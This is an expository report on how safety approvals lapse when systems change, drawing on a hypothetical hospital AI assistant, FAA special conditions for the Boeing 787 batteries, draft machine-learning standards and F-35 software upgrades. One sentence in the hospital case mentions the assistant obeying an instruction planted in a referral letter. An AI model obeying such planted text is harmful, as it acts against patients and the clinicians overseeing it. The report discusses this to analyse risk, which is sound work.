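# Keeping safety requirements valid when a system's capabilities change after approval

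## What an approval covers and how it stops holding

A safety approval is a decision by a regulator, developer or other accountable body that people may use a particular system for a stated purpose. An airliner needs one before it carries passengers, and many medical devices need one before sale. AI developers and the hospitals that buy from them now make similar decisions about AI systems. The decision applies to the system as it was at the time. Later, the manufacturer may fit a stronger engine, the supplier may replace the model behind a software product, or users may put the system to a use nobody anticipated. The certificate usually stays in force until somebody amends or withdraws it, so an approval can remain legally valid after the reasons for granting it no longer hold.

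### What the approver signs

An approval consists of a version of the system, a list of requirements, evidence that this version meets them, and assumptions about how and where people will use it.

A requirement states what a system must do, or must never do, to win approval. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) locates requirements in the world outside the machine, using the example of a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The zoo requires that entries never exceed payments, but the software cannot observe anyone entering. It receives a signal when a visitor inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the mechanism. Meeting the requirement therefore also depends on facts about the turnstile, for instance that a locked barrier will not move and that each push admits one visitor. If two children can squeeze through on one push, entries can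 exceed payments even when the software works exactly as specified.

In US law, a type certificate is the approval of an aircraft design. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Type certificate* section, the certificate includes the design, the operating limitations, a data sheet, the regulations with which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recorded compliance, and any other conditions. The *Type design* section of the same code defines the design, starting with the drawings and specifications that set the configuration.

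The regulations on that list are the core of the certification basis, which is the set of rules, each in a stated edition, that an aircraft design must meet. The edition matters because the FAA keeps amending its rules, so an older design can comply fully with its own basis and still not meet the rules the agency would apply to a new one.

The baseline is the approved version against which the approver compares a change. *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016), the FAA's guidance on modified aircraft, defines a baseline as one unique configuration. The model name doesn't reliably identify that configuration because manufacturers choose names for business reasons, so "vastly different" aircraft can share a name and nearly identical ones can have different names. The guidance defines the assumptions used for certification as the evaluations and decisions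 that led to approval of the baseline's characteristics. Examples include the methods of showing compliance, the speed and altitude limits, the aircraft's role and, where necessary, the pilots' training.

AI products have the same problem with names, and their baseline is harder to define. Srivastava (2026) proposes *R-BED*, a method for authorising AI systems, and argues that a deployment decision concerns a "configured system", meaning the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data, memory, safeguards and operating context. Under this definition, a chatbot with access to a bank account is a different system to approve from the same chatbot without it. Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether the method improves decisions, but the definition does not depend on that.

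A capability is something a system can do, whether or not anyone asked for it. People discover an AI model's capabilities largely by trying it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that performance depends heavily on the test examples and the prompt, which makes it difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot perform some dangerous task. This weakens the evidence for any requirement that a system must never do something, because a test shows only what the system did with those prompts at that time.

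Systems can gain new capabilities in several ways. Air forces field block upgrades, which are packages of hardware and software changes for aircraft already in service. A model update replaces the AI model inside a product with another version, and a supplier can do this without changing anything the user sees. Operators can also add capabilities without a new model by allowing more computation for each answer or by adding scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and the ability to act in several steps.

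### Three ways the approval fails

In a hypothetical case, a hospital approves an AI assistant that reads a patient's notes and writes a one-page summary for the doctor on duty. The hospital requires that fewer than one in 200 summaries omit a recorded allergy and that none add a diagnosis that is not in the notes. Clinicians check 1,000 summaries and find no omitted allergies or added diagnoses. The hospital approves the assistant on the assumption that a doctor will read each summary alongside the notes and that the assistant can only produce text.

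English hospitals follow a similar process for a related product, the "ambient scribe", which turns a spoken consultation into a written record. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells them to assign a Clinical Safety Officer, keep a hazard log and develop a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It also tells them to make sure users approve any output before anyone acts on it.

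In June the supplier of the invented assistant replaces its model with a newer one. The hospital's evidence, 1,000 summaries with no missed allergies, applies only to the old model. If the true rate of missed allergies were p, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 independent notes would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls below 5% once p passes about 0.003. So the hospital could say with 95% confidence that the old model missed fewer than about 3 allergies in 1,000 notes, inside its limit of 5. It has no observations of the new model, and so no bound on its rate of missed allergies. The new model may well be better overall, but the supplier's benchmark scores will not show whether it is better at allergies. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with robots, likewise argues that a deployment claim can lapse without an obvious failure, and that a higher average benchmark score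 is not reason enough to deploy an update. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) extends this concern to retraining, refreshed data, scaffolding changes and new tools, since any of them can alter the risk and invalidate static evidence.

Suppose the hospital now tests the new model and it passes. The summaries read so well that, by August, doctors have stopped opening the notes. The software is sound and the test results are current, but an assumption has become false. Srivastava's formula for expected loss shows where the damage comes in:

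expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity of the harm

The hospital's tests relate to the first factor and the doctor's check to the second. Suppose the old model missed 2 allergies in 1,000 notes and doctors caught nine in ten of those omissions, so 2 in 10,000 got through. The new model misses half as many, 1 in 1,000, but nobody is checking, so 10 in 10,000 get through, five times as many as before. NHS England lists overreliance by users among the risks of ambient scribes, and a better model plausibly increases that risk.

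An assumption can also fail without any update. *What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004), a draft textbook chapter, describes a password system that keeps an office secure but fails in a care home, where residents share their passwords because they cannot remember them. Attackers can change too. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) wanted developers of risk models to record each assumption with its evidence and a level of confidence, so that people can see which assumptions new information undermines. They did not agree on how often to update a risk model, though most thought a substantive change in the evidence should prompt an update and that a fixed schedule was not enough.

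In the autumn the supplier gives the assistant tools that let it order blood tests and scans without asking a doctor. The assumption that it only produces text is now false. The larger problem is that the hospital never wrote a requirement about ordering tests. The assistant could order a scan for the wrong patient, repeat a blood test that another ward took that morning, or obey an instruction that somebody planted in a referral letter, all without omitting an allergy or inventing a diagnosis. Of the three failures, this is probably the hardest to notice from inside the approval process, because the assistant still passes the hospital's original checks, and those results are accurate, but none of the checks covers ordering tests.

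Aviation regulators have a routine for updating safety requirements when an approved design changes. In an example from the FAA guidance, a manufacturer adds a flight-critical electronic display to an airliner that was approved under rules that don't address lightning protection. The FAA requires compliance with the later lightning rules, even though the change is too small to require compliance with all the latest rules. If no edition of the rules fits a novel feature, the FAA writes a special condition, which is a rule for that one design.

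The change to the invented assistant would make it a medical device under British regulation. *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), from the UK medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, gives the example of a scribe that only summarises a consultation for a clinician to review, which is not a medical device, and one that saves the record without review, decides which follow-up tests the patient needs and orders them, which is. The MHRA expects manufacturers to check whether the device rules apply whenever they change their product.

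That duty works best when a change has a release date, but some changes happen without one. NHS England warns that products built on large language models may introduce new functions unintentionally or through a user's own instructions. A doctor who adds "and tell me what you think is wrong" to a request may get a diagnosis from a tool that the hospital approved only for summaries. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, which records a February 2026 discussion and is not a statement of policy, describes the same risk of capabilities beyond the validated scope. Delegates at the workshop complained that the regulator had inherited classification rules developed for "static" devices.

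### Testing again and deciding again

Re-evaluation means gathering evidence about the changed system, while re-approval means that an accountable person decides again whether the risk is acceptable. In everyday speech, people often use one word for both ("they'll have to recertify it"), which leaves unclear who has to do what.

In US government practice, assessing an information system and authorising it are separate tasks, as set out in *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) from NIST, the federal standards institute. NIST's *CA-6*, a security control on authorisation, reserves authorisation for a named senior official. Rise8, a software company that works for the US government, reproduces the official definition of reauthorisation as a "single point-in-time risk determination and risk acceptance decision". Either the passage of time or an event can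 prompt reauthorisation.

Retesting and a new approval decision can each happen without the other. When the new model arrives in June, the hospital can check another 1,000 summaries, find nothing wrong and let the original approval stand, provided its own rules allow that for a change of this size. If the hospital instead wants to use the unchanged assistant in its emergency department, where the notes are similar but a doctor has thirty seconds to read them, the test results may still apply. Somebody still has to decide whether the hospital accepts the risk, because the first approval assumed a doctor with more time to read. The ordering tools need both a decision and tests. The hospital must first decide what it would require of software that orders scans, because until then it has no requirements to test against.

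*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes an impact analysis for each safety-relevant change. A minor change may need only targeted regression tests, which check whether an update has broken something that worked before. A change to the system's physical authority, its exposure to hazards or its core behaviour may need a renewed evaluation of the whole system. This is sensible, but it covers only testing and leaves open who signs off on the changed system. In US civil aviation, the applicant has to show that the changed design complies, and the FAA makes the final decision on how large the change is and which rules apply.

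Approvals also differ in what happens if nobody acts. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, cites the aviation standard for software tools that engineers use in certification work. When a qualified tool moves to a new setting, its qualification lapses unless the applicant demonstrates that the new setting is equivalent to the old one. Zietsman finds no AI rule that sets a comparable requirement for the documents that direct an AI system, such as its standing instructions, and concludes that they have "implicit permanent validity". The paper promotes its own framework for such documents, and its finding is narrower than it sounds, because the MHRA already asks manufacturers to reassess every change to a product. Still, the defaults do seem to differ, since the hospital's approval lasts until someone challenges it.

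### Why aircraft are a useful comparison

Aircraft stay in service long after the circumstances of their approval have changed. The US Department of Defense plans on a 77-year life cycle for the F-35, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025), an audit for Congress. Over such long periods, operators change the engines, the electronics and the missions, and regulators have had to work out what each kind of change requires them to review again. The FAA guidance alone contains fifteen tables of example changes to airplanes, helicopters, engines and propellers, sorted by how much new scrutiny each one needs, while no AI regulator has a comparable collection of settled cases.

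In aviation, investigators such as the US National Transportation Safety Board also publish their findings after an airliner crashes, and sometimes they find fault with the approval itself. Outsiders can therefore check how an approval procedure performed. This is much harder with AI systems because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the public has limited knowledge of how developers evaluate, safeguard and deploy most of the advanced models.

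The comparison with aviation has a weak point, because aviation software rules expect engineers to trace each line of code to a requirement, and a trained model has no such lines. Zietsman quotes a study of neural networks in aviation that calls the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic". An aircraft engineer can often argue from the drawings that a change to the cabin won't affect the fuel system, but nobody can yet argue with the same confidence that a change to one part of a language model won't affect another.

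## Writing requirements for technology the rules did not foresee

An aircraft maker sometimes fits a device that nobody had built when the FAA wrote its rules. Moving to a later edition of the rules, as the agency did for lightning protection, doesn't help if no edition covers the device. Under *14 C.F.R. § 21.16*, the FAA writes a special condition if it finds that its rules lack adequate safety standards for a design because of a "novel or unusual design feature". The special condition must establish a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing rules.

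New requirements are warranted only when the technology is novel and the existing rules are inadequate for it. Someone then has to use engineering judgement to decide what "equivalent" means for a technology that fails in different ways from the old one, because the regulation has no formula for this.

### How the 787's batteries got their own rules

After a battery on a Boeing 787 caught fire, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed how the aircraft's batteries had been approved. According to its report, *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), Boeing told the FAA in September 2004 that it planned to use lithium-ion technology for two large batteries. One was the aircraft's main battery, and the other would start the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail. FAA staff compared the technology with the existing battery rules and in March 2006 recorded the gaps in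 an issue paper, a document used to track an open certification question.

The battery rules had fallen behind once before. According to the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2007) for the 787, the basic text dated from 1965, and the agency added paragraphs in 1977 and 1978 in response to fires in nickel-cadmium batteries. Lithium-ion cells brought new problems because they are more prone to thermal runaway, in which a cell's own heat raises its temperature and pressure until it vents or burns. Some also contain a flammable liquid, which the older aircraft batteries did not.

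In April 2007 the FAA published nine proposed conditions and invited comments. The agency's discussion of the replies mentions only the pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association. The union asked for a requirement that the crew have a way to put out a battery fire, then wrote again to stress that a fire from these batteries was unacceptable in any situation. The FAA replied that it shared the concern and that the conditions were intended to prevent such fires. It issued all nine as proposed, and they took effect that November.

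The conditions vary considerably in style. Condition 2 states a result, that the design "must preclude the occurrence of self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure". Condition 7 specifies equipment, requiring automatic control of the charging rate and a warning system that can disconnect the battery from its charger. Condition 6 requires protection against the most heat that the battery could generate in a short circuit "of the battery or of its individual cells". So the FAA's engineers had considered short circuits in single cells, the kind of failure that started the 2013 fire.

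Boeing then drew up a certification plan listing the tests and analyses it would use to show compliance, and the FAA approved the plan. Boeing's contractor Thales and the battery manufacturer, GS Yuasa, carried out the battery tests and analyses, and Boeing reviewed them. FAA engineers and Boeing employees authorised to act for the agency checked the safety assessment. The FAA approved the aircraft in August 2011, almost seven years after Boeing had first mentioned the batteries.

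The conditions became part of the 787's certification basis and applied only to that design. The FAA wrote separate *Special Conditions* (2007) for lithium-ion batteries on the Boeing 777-300ER, and *Special Conditions* (2009) for lithium batteries that another company was adding to Airbus A330s. Writing rules one design at a time is slow, but it lets a regulator act before it understands a technology well enough to write a general rule.

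The earliest step is probably the hardest to copy for AI systems, because a developer may learn of a new capability only weeks before release. The FAA knew about the batteries years ahead because Boeing had chosen them and told the agency.

### Two failures in 52,000 hours

In its 2009 safety assessment, Boeing considered two ways a battery could endanger the aircraft. It set a limit of one event in a billion flight hours for smoke with fire, which it classed as catastrophic, and one in 10 million for smoke without fire, which it classed as hazardous. Boeing concluded that only overcharging could cause a fire. It estimated that cells would vent about once in 10 million flight hours, which was right at the limit for smoke without fire.

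On 7 January 2013 a battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston. The aircraft was less than three weeks old and had flown 169 hours. Nine days later the main battery of an All Nippon Airways 787 failed over Japan, and the crew made an emergency landing. The NTSB confirmed that cells had vented in both batteries, and that the entire fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours by then.

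If Boeing's rate had been right, and failures had been independent of one another, the number of failures would have followed a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare events that happen at a constant average rate:

expected failures = 52,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.0052

P(two or more) = 1 − e^(−0.0052) × (1 + 0.0052) ≈ 0.0000135, or about 1 in 74,000

The NTSB gives the rate "for the 787 battery", and each aircraft carries two. If Boeing meant the rate to apply to each battery, the expected number doubles and the chance rises to about 1 in 19,000, which is still too small to make the estimate plausible.

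These figures are the chance of seeing two failures if the estimate was right, not the chance that it was right. Comparing the estimate with another possible rate helps to judge it. If the true rate had been one failure in 100,000 hours, the chance of two or more failures would have been about 10%, some 7,000 times higher than under Boeing's rate. Anyone who had taken both rates seriously beforehand should have abandoned Boeing's after the second failure. The true rate is still uncertain, because two failures in 52,000 hours are compatible, at 95% confidence, with anything from about one in 7,000 hours to one in 215,000. Even the lowest rate in that range is more than 40 times Boeing's estimate.

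The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that battery failures are independent. Batteries from one factory can share a defect, so their failures tend to cluster. The NTSB found that GS Yuasa's manufacturing process could introduce defects that lead to short circuits, but FlightGlobal reported that Japanese investigators could not pinpoint the cause of the second failure. A shared defect would make two failures less of a coincidence, but it would also be a cause of failure that the estimate did not include.

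The estimate came from about 14,000 similar cells that GS Yuasa had made for industrial use, none of which had failed. A record with no failures can support a very low rate if it is long enough. If those cells had run continuously for two years, they would have accumulated about 245 million hours. The reasoning that the hospital applied to its 1,000 summaries would then give a rate below about one failure in 80 million hours per cell, or one in 10 million hours for a battery of eight cells. The size of the estimate was therefore not absurd, and the NTSB accepted that the method was normal practice for components used under similar conditions.

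It was unclear whether the conditions were similar. The NTSB found no documented comparison of how the industrial and aircraft cells would be used, or in what environment. An aircraft battery, unlike an industrial one, goes through changes of altitude on every flight, for example.

More relevant evidence came from two failures of development batteries for the 787. One battery caught fire at a supplier's building in November 2006, and another vented during a test of the electrical system in July 2009. The FAA knew about both events. Investigators suspected an internal short circuit each time, and the engineers responded by adding protection against faulty charging and over-discharge. Those changes may have been worthwhile, but they did nothing to stop a short circuit in one cell from spreading to the others.

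### What the tests had left out

Boeing assumed that if one cell short-circuited and overheated, the other seven would not overheat too. GS Yuasa carried out the only documented test designed to examine this assumption in November 2006, ten months before the FAA finalised the special conditions. Engineers drove a steel nail through one cell of a fully charged battery to cause a short circuit. The cell released smoke, and its neighbours warmed up but did not vent.

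After the 2013 failures, the NTSB and the testing company UL repeated the experiment at the battery's maximum operating temperature. The Japan Transport Safety Board ran three tests, two of them with the metal battery case grounded and the charger connected, as on the aircraft.

| Who tested | Temperature | Case grounded? | Did the runaway spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | about 10–15°C | No | No |
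| NTSB and UL | 70°C | No | Yes, to every cell |
| Japan Transport Safety Board | 70°C | Yes | Yes |
| Japan Transport Safety Board | 30°C | Yes | Yes |
| Japan Transport Safety Board | 30°C | No | No |

The evidence is limited to one trial of each kind, but the pattern is fairly clear. The runaway spread when the battery was hot or connected as on the aircraft. GS Yuasa had tested a cool, ungrounded battery, which was also a pre-production version that differed from the design the FAA later certified.

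Even the maximum operating temperature came from older technology. Boeing had set it at 70°C, the same as for nickel-cadmium batteries on other aircraft. In tests by the NTSB and UL, the 787's cells began to heat themselves at 62°C. A battery could therefore be within its approved limits while its cells were heating toward thermal runaway.

The NTSB also asked why none of the reviewers had caught this. Boeing's safety assessment did not state the assumption that a runaway would stay within one cell, so reviewers had no written assumption to challenge. The certification documents also did not link each special condition to the relevant hazards, assumptions and tests. If they had, a reviewer starting from condition 2 would probably have noticed that no certification test put a cell into thermal runaway. The NTSB held Boeing responsible for the missing design requirements and the FAA for failing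 to notice the omission.

Boeing and the FAA were less critical. A Boeing representative said at the NTSB's hearing that the company had used "state of the art" testing, and a joint FAA–Boeing review concluded in 2014 that the 787 was soundly designed and met its intended safety level. The review's conclusion may well be true of the aircraft as a whole, but it is hard to reconcile with the battery's record.

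The draft guidance that Boeing was using already recommended building extra caution into the analysis or the design when a critical assumption could not be fully justified. Boeing did this after the failures by putting more insulation between the cells and enclosing the battery in a sealed steel box with a duct to the outside, so that the aircraft should survive even if every cell burns. The special conditions had not required that much protection. In January 2014 a technician at Narita airport saw white smoke coming from under another 787, which the Japan Civil Aviation Bureau's *Assessment Report* (2014) classed as a battery event. A design that allows for a failed cell seems wiser than one that depends on correctly estimating how often cells fail.

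### Rules that last and rules that are easy to check

Condition 7 is a prescriptive rule, which specifies features of the design. Condition 2 is a performance-based rule, which specifies a result and lets the manufacturer choose how to achieve it. In 2016 the FAA's *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* proposed replacing the prescriptive design requirements in Part 23, the agency's rules for small aircraft, with performance-based standards. The FAA adopted the change later that year as Amendment 23-64.

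Under the old Part 23, even fairly ordinary features could require extra rules. The FAA had to write *Special Conditions* (2007) for the Javelin, a small jet, to cover its flight performance, handling and operating limits, partly because of where its engines were. Rules written around a typical aircraft of their day are likely to need additions when a designer arranges the parts differently.

The history of the battery rules suggests that performance-based wording lasts longer. The detailed requirements needed additions for nickel-cadmium batteries and a substitute for lithium-ion ones, but the FAA could apply its general rule on flammable fluids to the 787's batteries unchanged, though it had never used that rule for batteries on large airliners before. Condition 2 also stayed in use after the failure it was supposed to prevent had occurred. The FAA's *Special conditions* (2022), written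 for later lithium batteries, still requires manufacturers to prevent "self-sustaining, uncontrollable increases in temperature or pressure".

The drawback of looser wording is that a manufacturer cannot tell from the rule what it will have to do. An inspector can check condition 7 by looking for the charging control and the disconnect device, but to check condition 2, someone has to decide which tests would be convincing. The FAA's view of that changed. It certified the 787 without a thermal runaway test. After the failures, it told the NTSB that it would use issue papers to tell new applicants which tests were acceptable while an industry committee revised its battery standard. A company that designed one battery in 2010 and another in 2014 could have faced very different test programmes under almost the same rule. Looser wording also makes it easier for the applicant and the regulator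 to agree on a test that is too weak, as they did with the 787.

Regulators can recover some predictability by keeping the goal in the regulation and putting the test methods in a separate standard that experts can revise more quickly. Under the new Part 23, for example, manufacturers can show compliance through industry standards that the FAA has accepted. This arrangement seems better for a fast-moving technology, provided that someone revises the standard and applies the lessons to products already in service.

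Another limit of performance-based wording is that it protects a rule against new ways of doing the same job, but much less against a system that takes on a different job. This matters more for AI than for batteries. Condition 2 lasted because the battery's job stayed the same. The hospital's requirements for its AI assistant were also performance-based, and they remained valid when the model changed but not when the assistant gained ordering tools.

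### Requirements for machine learning

Machine learning created a gap in the rules that a few special conditions could not fill, because engineers cannot trace a trained model back to requirements. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write industry standards for aviation, set up a joint committee on the problem in 2019. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) described what a new standard would need to contain.

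The committee's draft standard is called ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by committee members to an FAA meeting, explains how the draft works. Under the draft, engineers define a "machine learning constituent", one or more models together with the data processing they need to run, and assess it as a single unit. They set requirements for the wider system and use these to determine how well the model must perform, how good its data must be and how developers should build it. Safety then depends largely on whether the model's errors stay below agreed thresholds.

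Because this is weaker than tracing each line of code, the committee has restricted where engineers can use the draft standard. Aviation grades software by the harm its failure could cause, from level A for catastrophic failures to level E for those with no effect on safety. The draft goes no higher than level C, so it excludes software whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous, the two classes Boeing assigned to its battery failures. It also covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. The committee has left reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for a later issue.

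The standard is late. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. That month, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development. EUROCAE's working group page describes it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing regulatory specifications alongside this work. In November 2025 it published a proposal on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, which it presents as a response to the requirements in the EU's AI Act. The proposal sets out a general framework, which a second proposal is supposed to connect to the rules for particular areas of aviation. *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, from Avionics and Testing Innovations, gave 2026 as the date for the second proposal. The agency's list of *Notices of Proposed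 Amendment (NPAs)* did not yet include it in late May, and in September Ryan's (2026) *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the agency was still moving toward requirements for each area. Aviation therefore has two detailed drafts for machine learning, and neither is final.

One part of EASA's proposal might have helped with the 787. In Halldale's article *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says organisations will have to define the conditions in which an AI system will operate and ensure that the training and test data represent them. A comparable duty for battery data would have required someone to compare the working life of the industrial cells with that of an aircraft battery.

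Neither draft allows a model to keep learning in service. The SAE and EUROCAE standard excludes adaptive models. EASA told Halldale that learning must take place offline, and that developers must introduce new versions through "controlled and documented change processes" and monitor performance in operation. Ruling out learning in service keeps the approved baseline fixed, but it also makes each improvement to a model a change to an approved product, and someone has to decide how much checking that change needs.

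Some pilots doubt that even a fixed model belongs in the cockpit. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that AI in aircraft must meet the same standards as any other system, and that "black box" systems, whose processing people cannot understand or track, are unsuitable. If regulators fully accepted this view, they would have to reject the committee's approach, which relies on measured performance where engineers cannot trace how the model works. The ceiling at level C is a compromise that lets engineers gain experience with machine learning where a failure would do limited harm. They will not learn from that experience alone whether the same methods are good enough for a system that could bring down an aircraft.

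## Requirements and testing in the F-35's block upgrades

Lockheed Martin builds the F-35, a stealth fighter, for the US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps and for allied air forces. The Pentagon set the aircraft's requirements in 2000, when nobody could have predicted which missiles and radars it would face over decades of service, so the Pentagon has to keep changing both the aircraft and its requirements.

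Most of these requirements concern how well the aircraft fights, how often it breaks down and how long repairs take. They are not safety requirements in the way the 787's battery conditions were, and the Air Force reviews the airworthiness of modifications separately. The F-35's record therefore bears only partly on safety and is better evidence of what happens when engineers change software faster than testers can examine it.

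### Block 4 and its new computers

The Pentagon intends the Block 4 upgrade to deal with threats that have appeared since 2000. According to GAO, Congress's audit office, it includes new weapons, radar improvements and technology for avoiding collisions. In 2018 the programme planned to deliver 66 capabilities by 2026. Many of them need more computing power than the aircraft had, so the programme is also replacing the main processors, memory and cockpit displays through a hardware and software package called Technology Refresh 3, or TR-3. Nearly all F-35s in service still have its predecessor, TR-2.

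The programme planned to deliver Block 4 in small pieces, with squadrons receiving new software every six months. Each version would add some capabilities and correct faults in the last one. This schedule was attractive because a pilot with a faulty radar display would wait months for a correction instead of years. Planners also expected to rely more on simulation and less on flight tests.

Some of the upgrades also strain parts of the aircraft that nobody had planned to change. New electronics need more power and cooling than the programme originally projected, so the engine has to work harder and wears out sooner. Officials told GAO that the extra wear had added $38 billion to the aircraft's estimated lifetime cost. Approvals rest on assumptions like the original power and cooling projection, which failed because other parts of the aircraft changed.

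### Software that arrived faster than the tests

In February 2024 the Pentagon's operational test office, which judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions, assessed the upgrades so far. The public version of its report omits the classified results on combat performance but describes the upgrade process in detail. DOT&E (2024) concluded that the process was "not working as intended". The six-month timetable was unsustainable, and trying to meet it had delayed new capabilities beyond the programme's original schedules.

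The laboratories and test aircraft could not keep up. The programme had also not significantly expanded its simulators, so engineers fell back on flying the aircraft, fixing what went wrong and flying it again. New versions often destabilised functions that had worked in earlier ones. The programme moved to a 12-month cycle in December 2021, when flight tests of version 30R08 began.

The programme and the armed services decided not to release version 30R05 to the squadrons because it had significant unresolved deficiencies and the next version was already in development. That was probably the right decision, and it shows that they could still refuse an update.

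After more than two years of flight testing, 30R08 was still unfinished and had introduced new faults in functions that squadrons already had. The operational test team ordered a halt to testing because of two faults in the most severe category and poor stability, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, the office's annual report for fiscal 2024. Limited testing resumed in October.

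During fiscal 2025 the team wrote 17 more deficiency reports about 30R08, six of them in the most severe category. Many concerned capabilities that had worked in previous versions. In its annual report for that year, DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, the office treats this as a sign of inadequate integration and regression testing. It also gives the history of the last three versions for TR-2 aircraft:

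| Version | Iterations planned | Iterations needed | Planned release | Actual release | All planned capabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30R06 | 4 | 7 | April 2021 | September 2021 | Yes |
| 30R07 | 3 | 8 | May 2022 | May 2022 | No |
| 30R08 | 3 | At least 13 | March 2023 | None by the end of September 2025 | No |

Version 30R07 came out on time, but it needed more than twice the planned number of iterations and did not include everything the programme had promised. It would have looked like the best of the three versions if judged by release dates alone.

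A little arithmetic helps to explain why the six-month cycle failed. Versions 30R06 and 30R07 each took 13 months from first test flight to release. In a steady process, the average number of versions in testing is the rate at which new ones start multiplied by the time each one takes:

six-month cycle: (1 ÷ 6) × 13 ≈ 2.2 versions in testing at once

12-month cycle: (1 ÷ 12) × 13 ≈ 1.1 versions

The original plan therefore needed enough aircraft, laboratories and engineers to test two versions at once, and a fault in the older version could easily carry over into the newer one. Moving to 12 months between versions roughly halved the testing load, but only for versions that took 13 months. Version 30R08 had taken 45 months by the end of September 2025. A hospital that needs a year to evaluate an AI model would face the same problem if its supplier replaced the model every six months.

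The programme also had to maintain two lines of software, one for TR-2 and one for TR-3. DOT&E concluded in its fiscal 2024 report that the programme could not fix the older line while developing the newer one. It acknowledged that squadrons were getting software updates more often than during the aircraft's original development. But the more frequent updates were also stretching the teams that test whether the aircraft can withstand cyberattacks, and DOT&E expected some capabilities to enter service without full cybersecurity testing. The following year those teams carried out only three of nine scheduled tests, mainly because they had lost staff.

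By then most of the developmental test aircraft had moved to TR-3, so the programme borrowed aircraft from the operational testers. Developmental testers help engineers find faults, while operational testers judge the finished product. The operational team spent most of fiscal 2025 helping to debug 30R08. This was useful, but it took time from the independent evaluation, and people who have spent a year helping to fix a product may find it harder to reject.

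The plan for 30R07 included 14 live tests of a new guided bomb on the F-35B, which can land vertically. When the office wrote its 2024 assessment, the test team had completed only one, in September 2022. The programme had postponed the other 13 to later software versions, although the Marine Corps was already flying with 30R07.

### The same functions on new hardware

TR-3 should have been the easier task, because its first software only had to reproduce the capabilities of TR-2 aircraft on the new computers. Test pilots found that it did not start up reliably and that the radar and cockpit displays had problems. The armed services refused to accept TR-3 aircraft for a year, while Lockheed Martin kept building and parking them. The Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024, while deliveries were still paused.

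In July 2024 the services began accepting TR-3 aircraft with software in which engineers had disabled some combat functions to make the rest more stable. They use these aircraft for training, and the programme withholds about $5 million for each one. According to DOT&E, the US services had 158 TR-3 aircraft by the end of September 2025, none of them ready for combat. No TR-3 aircraft had completed a dedicated operational test.

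Accepting an aircraft for training alone is a reasonable compromise, since it limits how the aircraft is used and leaves the combat requirements in place. The restriction was also fairly easy to enforce, because pilots cannot use functions that the software lacks. A restriction written only in a manual would have been weaker.

### Tests and measures that stayed behind

The F-35's combat simulator, the Joint Simulation Environment, lets pilots fly against more threats than a test range can provide. Its developers finished it in 2023, and testers used it to complete the aircraft's initial operational tests with software version 30R02. By then the squadrons had 30R07. The simulator was not configured or accredited for software later than 30R02, so testers could not use it to test 30R06 or 30R07.

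A simulator contains a model of the aircraft, which needs its own update and checks whenever the aircraft changes. Work on adding 30R08 began in August 2024. In its report for 2024, DOT&E expected formal accreditation in fiscal 2026. A year later, it expected accreditation early in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. If that date holds, the simulator will be ready for 30R08 about five years after the software first flew.

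From 1 July 2022 to 26 October 2023, the test team also had no DOT&E-approved plan for testing suitability, the military's term for whether units can keep an aircraft available, reliable and in good repair. The only exception was a plan for a two-week test of the maintenance computers. The team kept collecting data during those 16 months, but an approved plan would have committed it in advance to what it would measure, making an inconvenient result harder to overlook. In 2024 DOT&E had still not assessed the suitability of the Block 4 upgrades.

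The office continued to judge the fleet's reliability against the original requirements document. Block 4 has its own, newer document, which left the reliability and maintenance requirements unchanged. Keeping them allows comparison over many years and prevents the programme from lowering a standard that the aircraft keeps missing. In fiscal 2023 the F-35A, the Air Force version, met two of three reliability requirements, the F-35B met one, and the F-35C, which the Navy flies from carriers, met none.

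The old measures are worse at detecting software failures. When the F-35's sensors and displays become unstable, the pilot may have to reset them in flight, which could have severe consequences in combat. The maintenance system cannot record these resets automatically, pilots seldom report them, and only the contractor's engineers have tools that can find them. DOT&E therefore warned that the reliability figures do not reflect software instability. The requirement could still be sound, since its definition of a critical failure includes equipment failures that stop a mission, but many software failures never enter the records used to produce the figures.

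According to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), the share of time in which F-35s could fly at least one of their missions fell from 67% in fiscal 2021 to 44% in fiscal 2025. Over the same period, the US fleet grew from about 450 aircraft to more than 800. Multiplying the two suggests that about 300 aircraft were usable at any moment in 2021 and about 350 in 2025, a gain of about 50 after the Pentagon added some 350 aircraft. This estimate is rough because the rates cover only aircraft that units hold.

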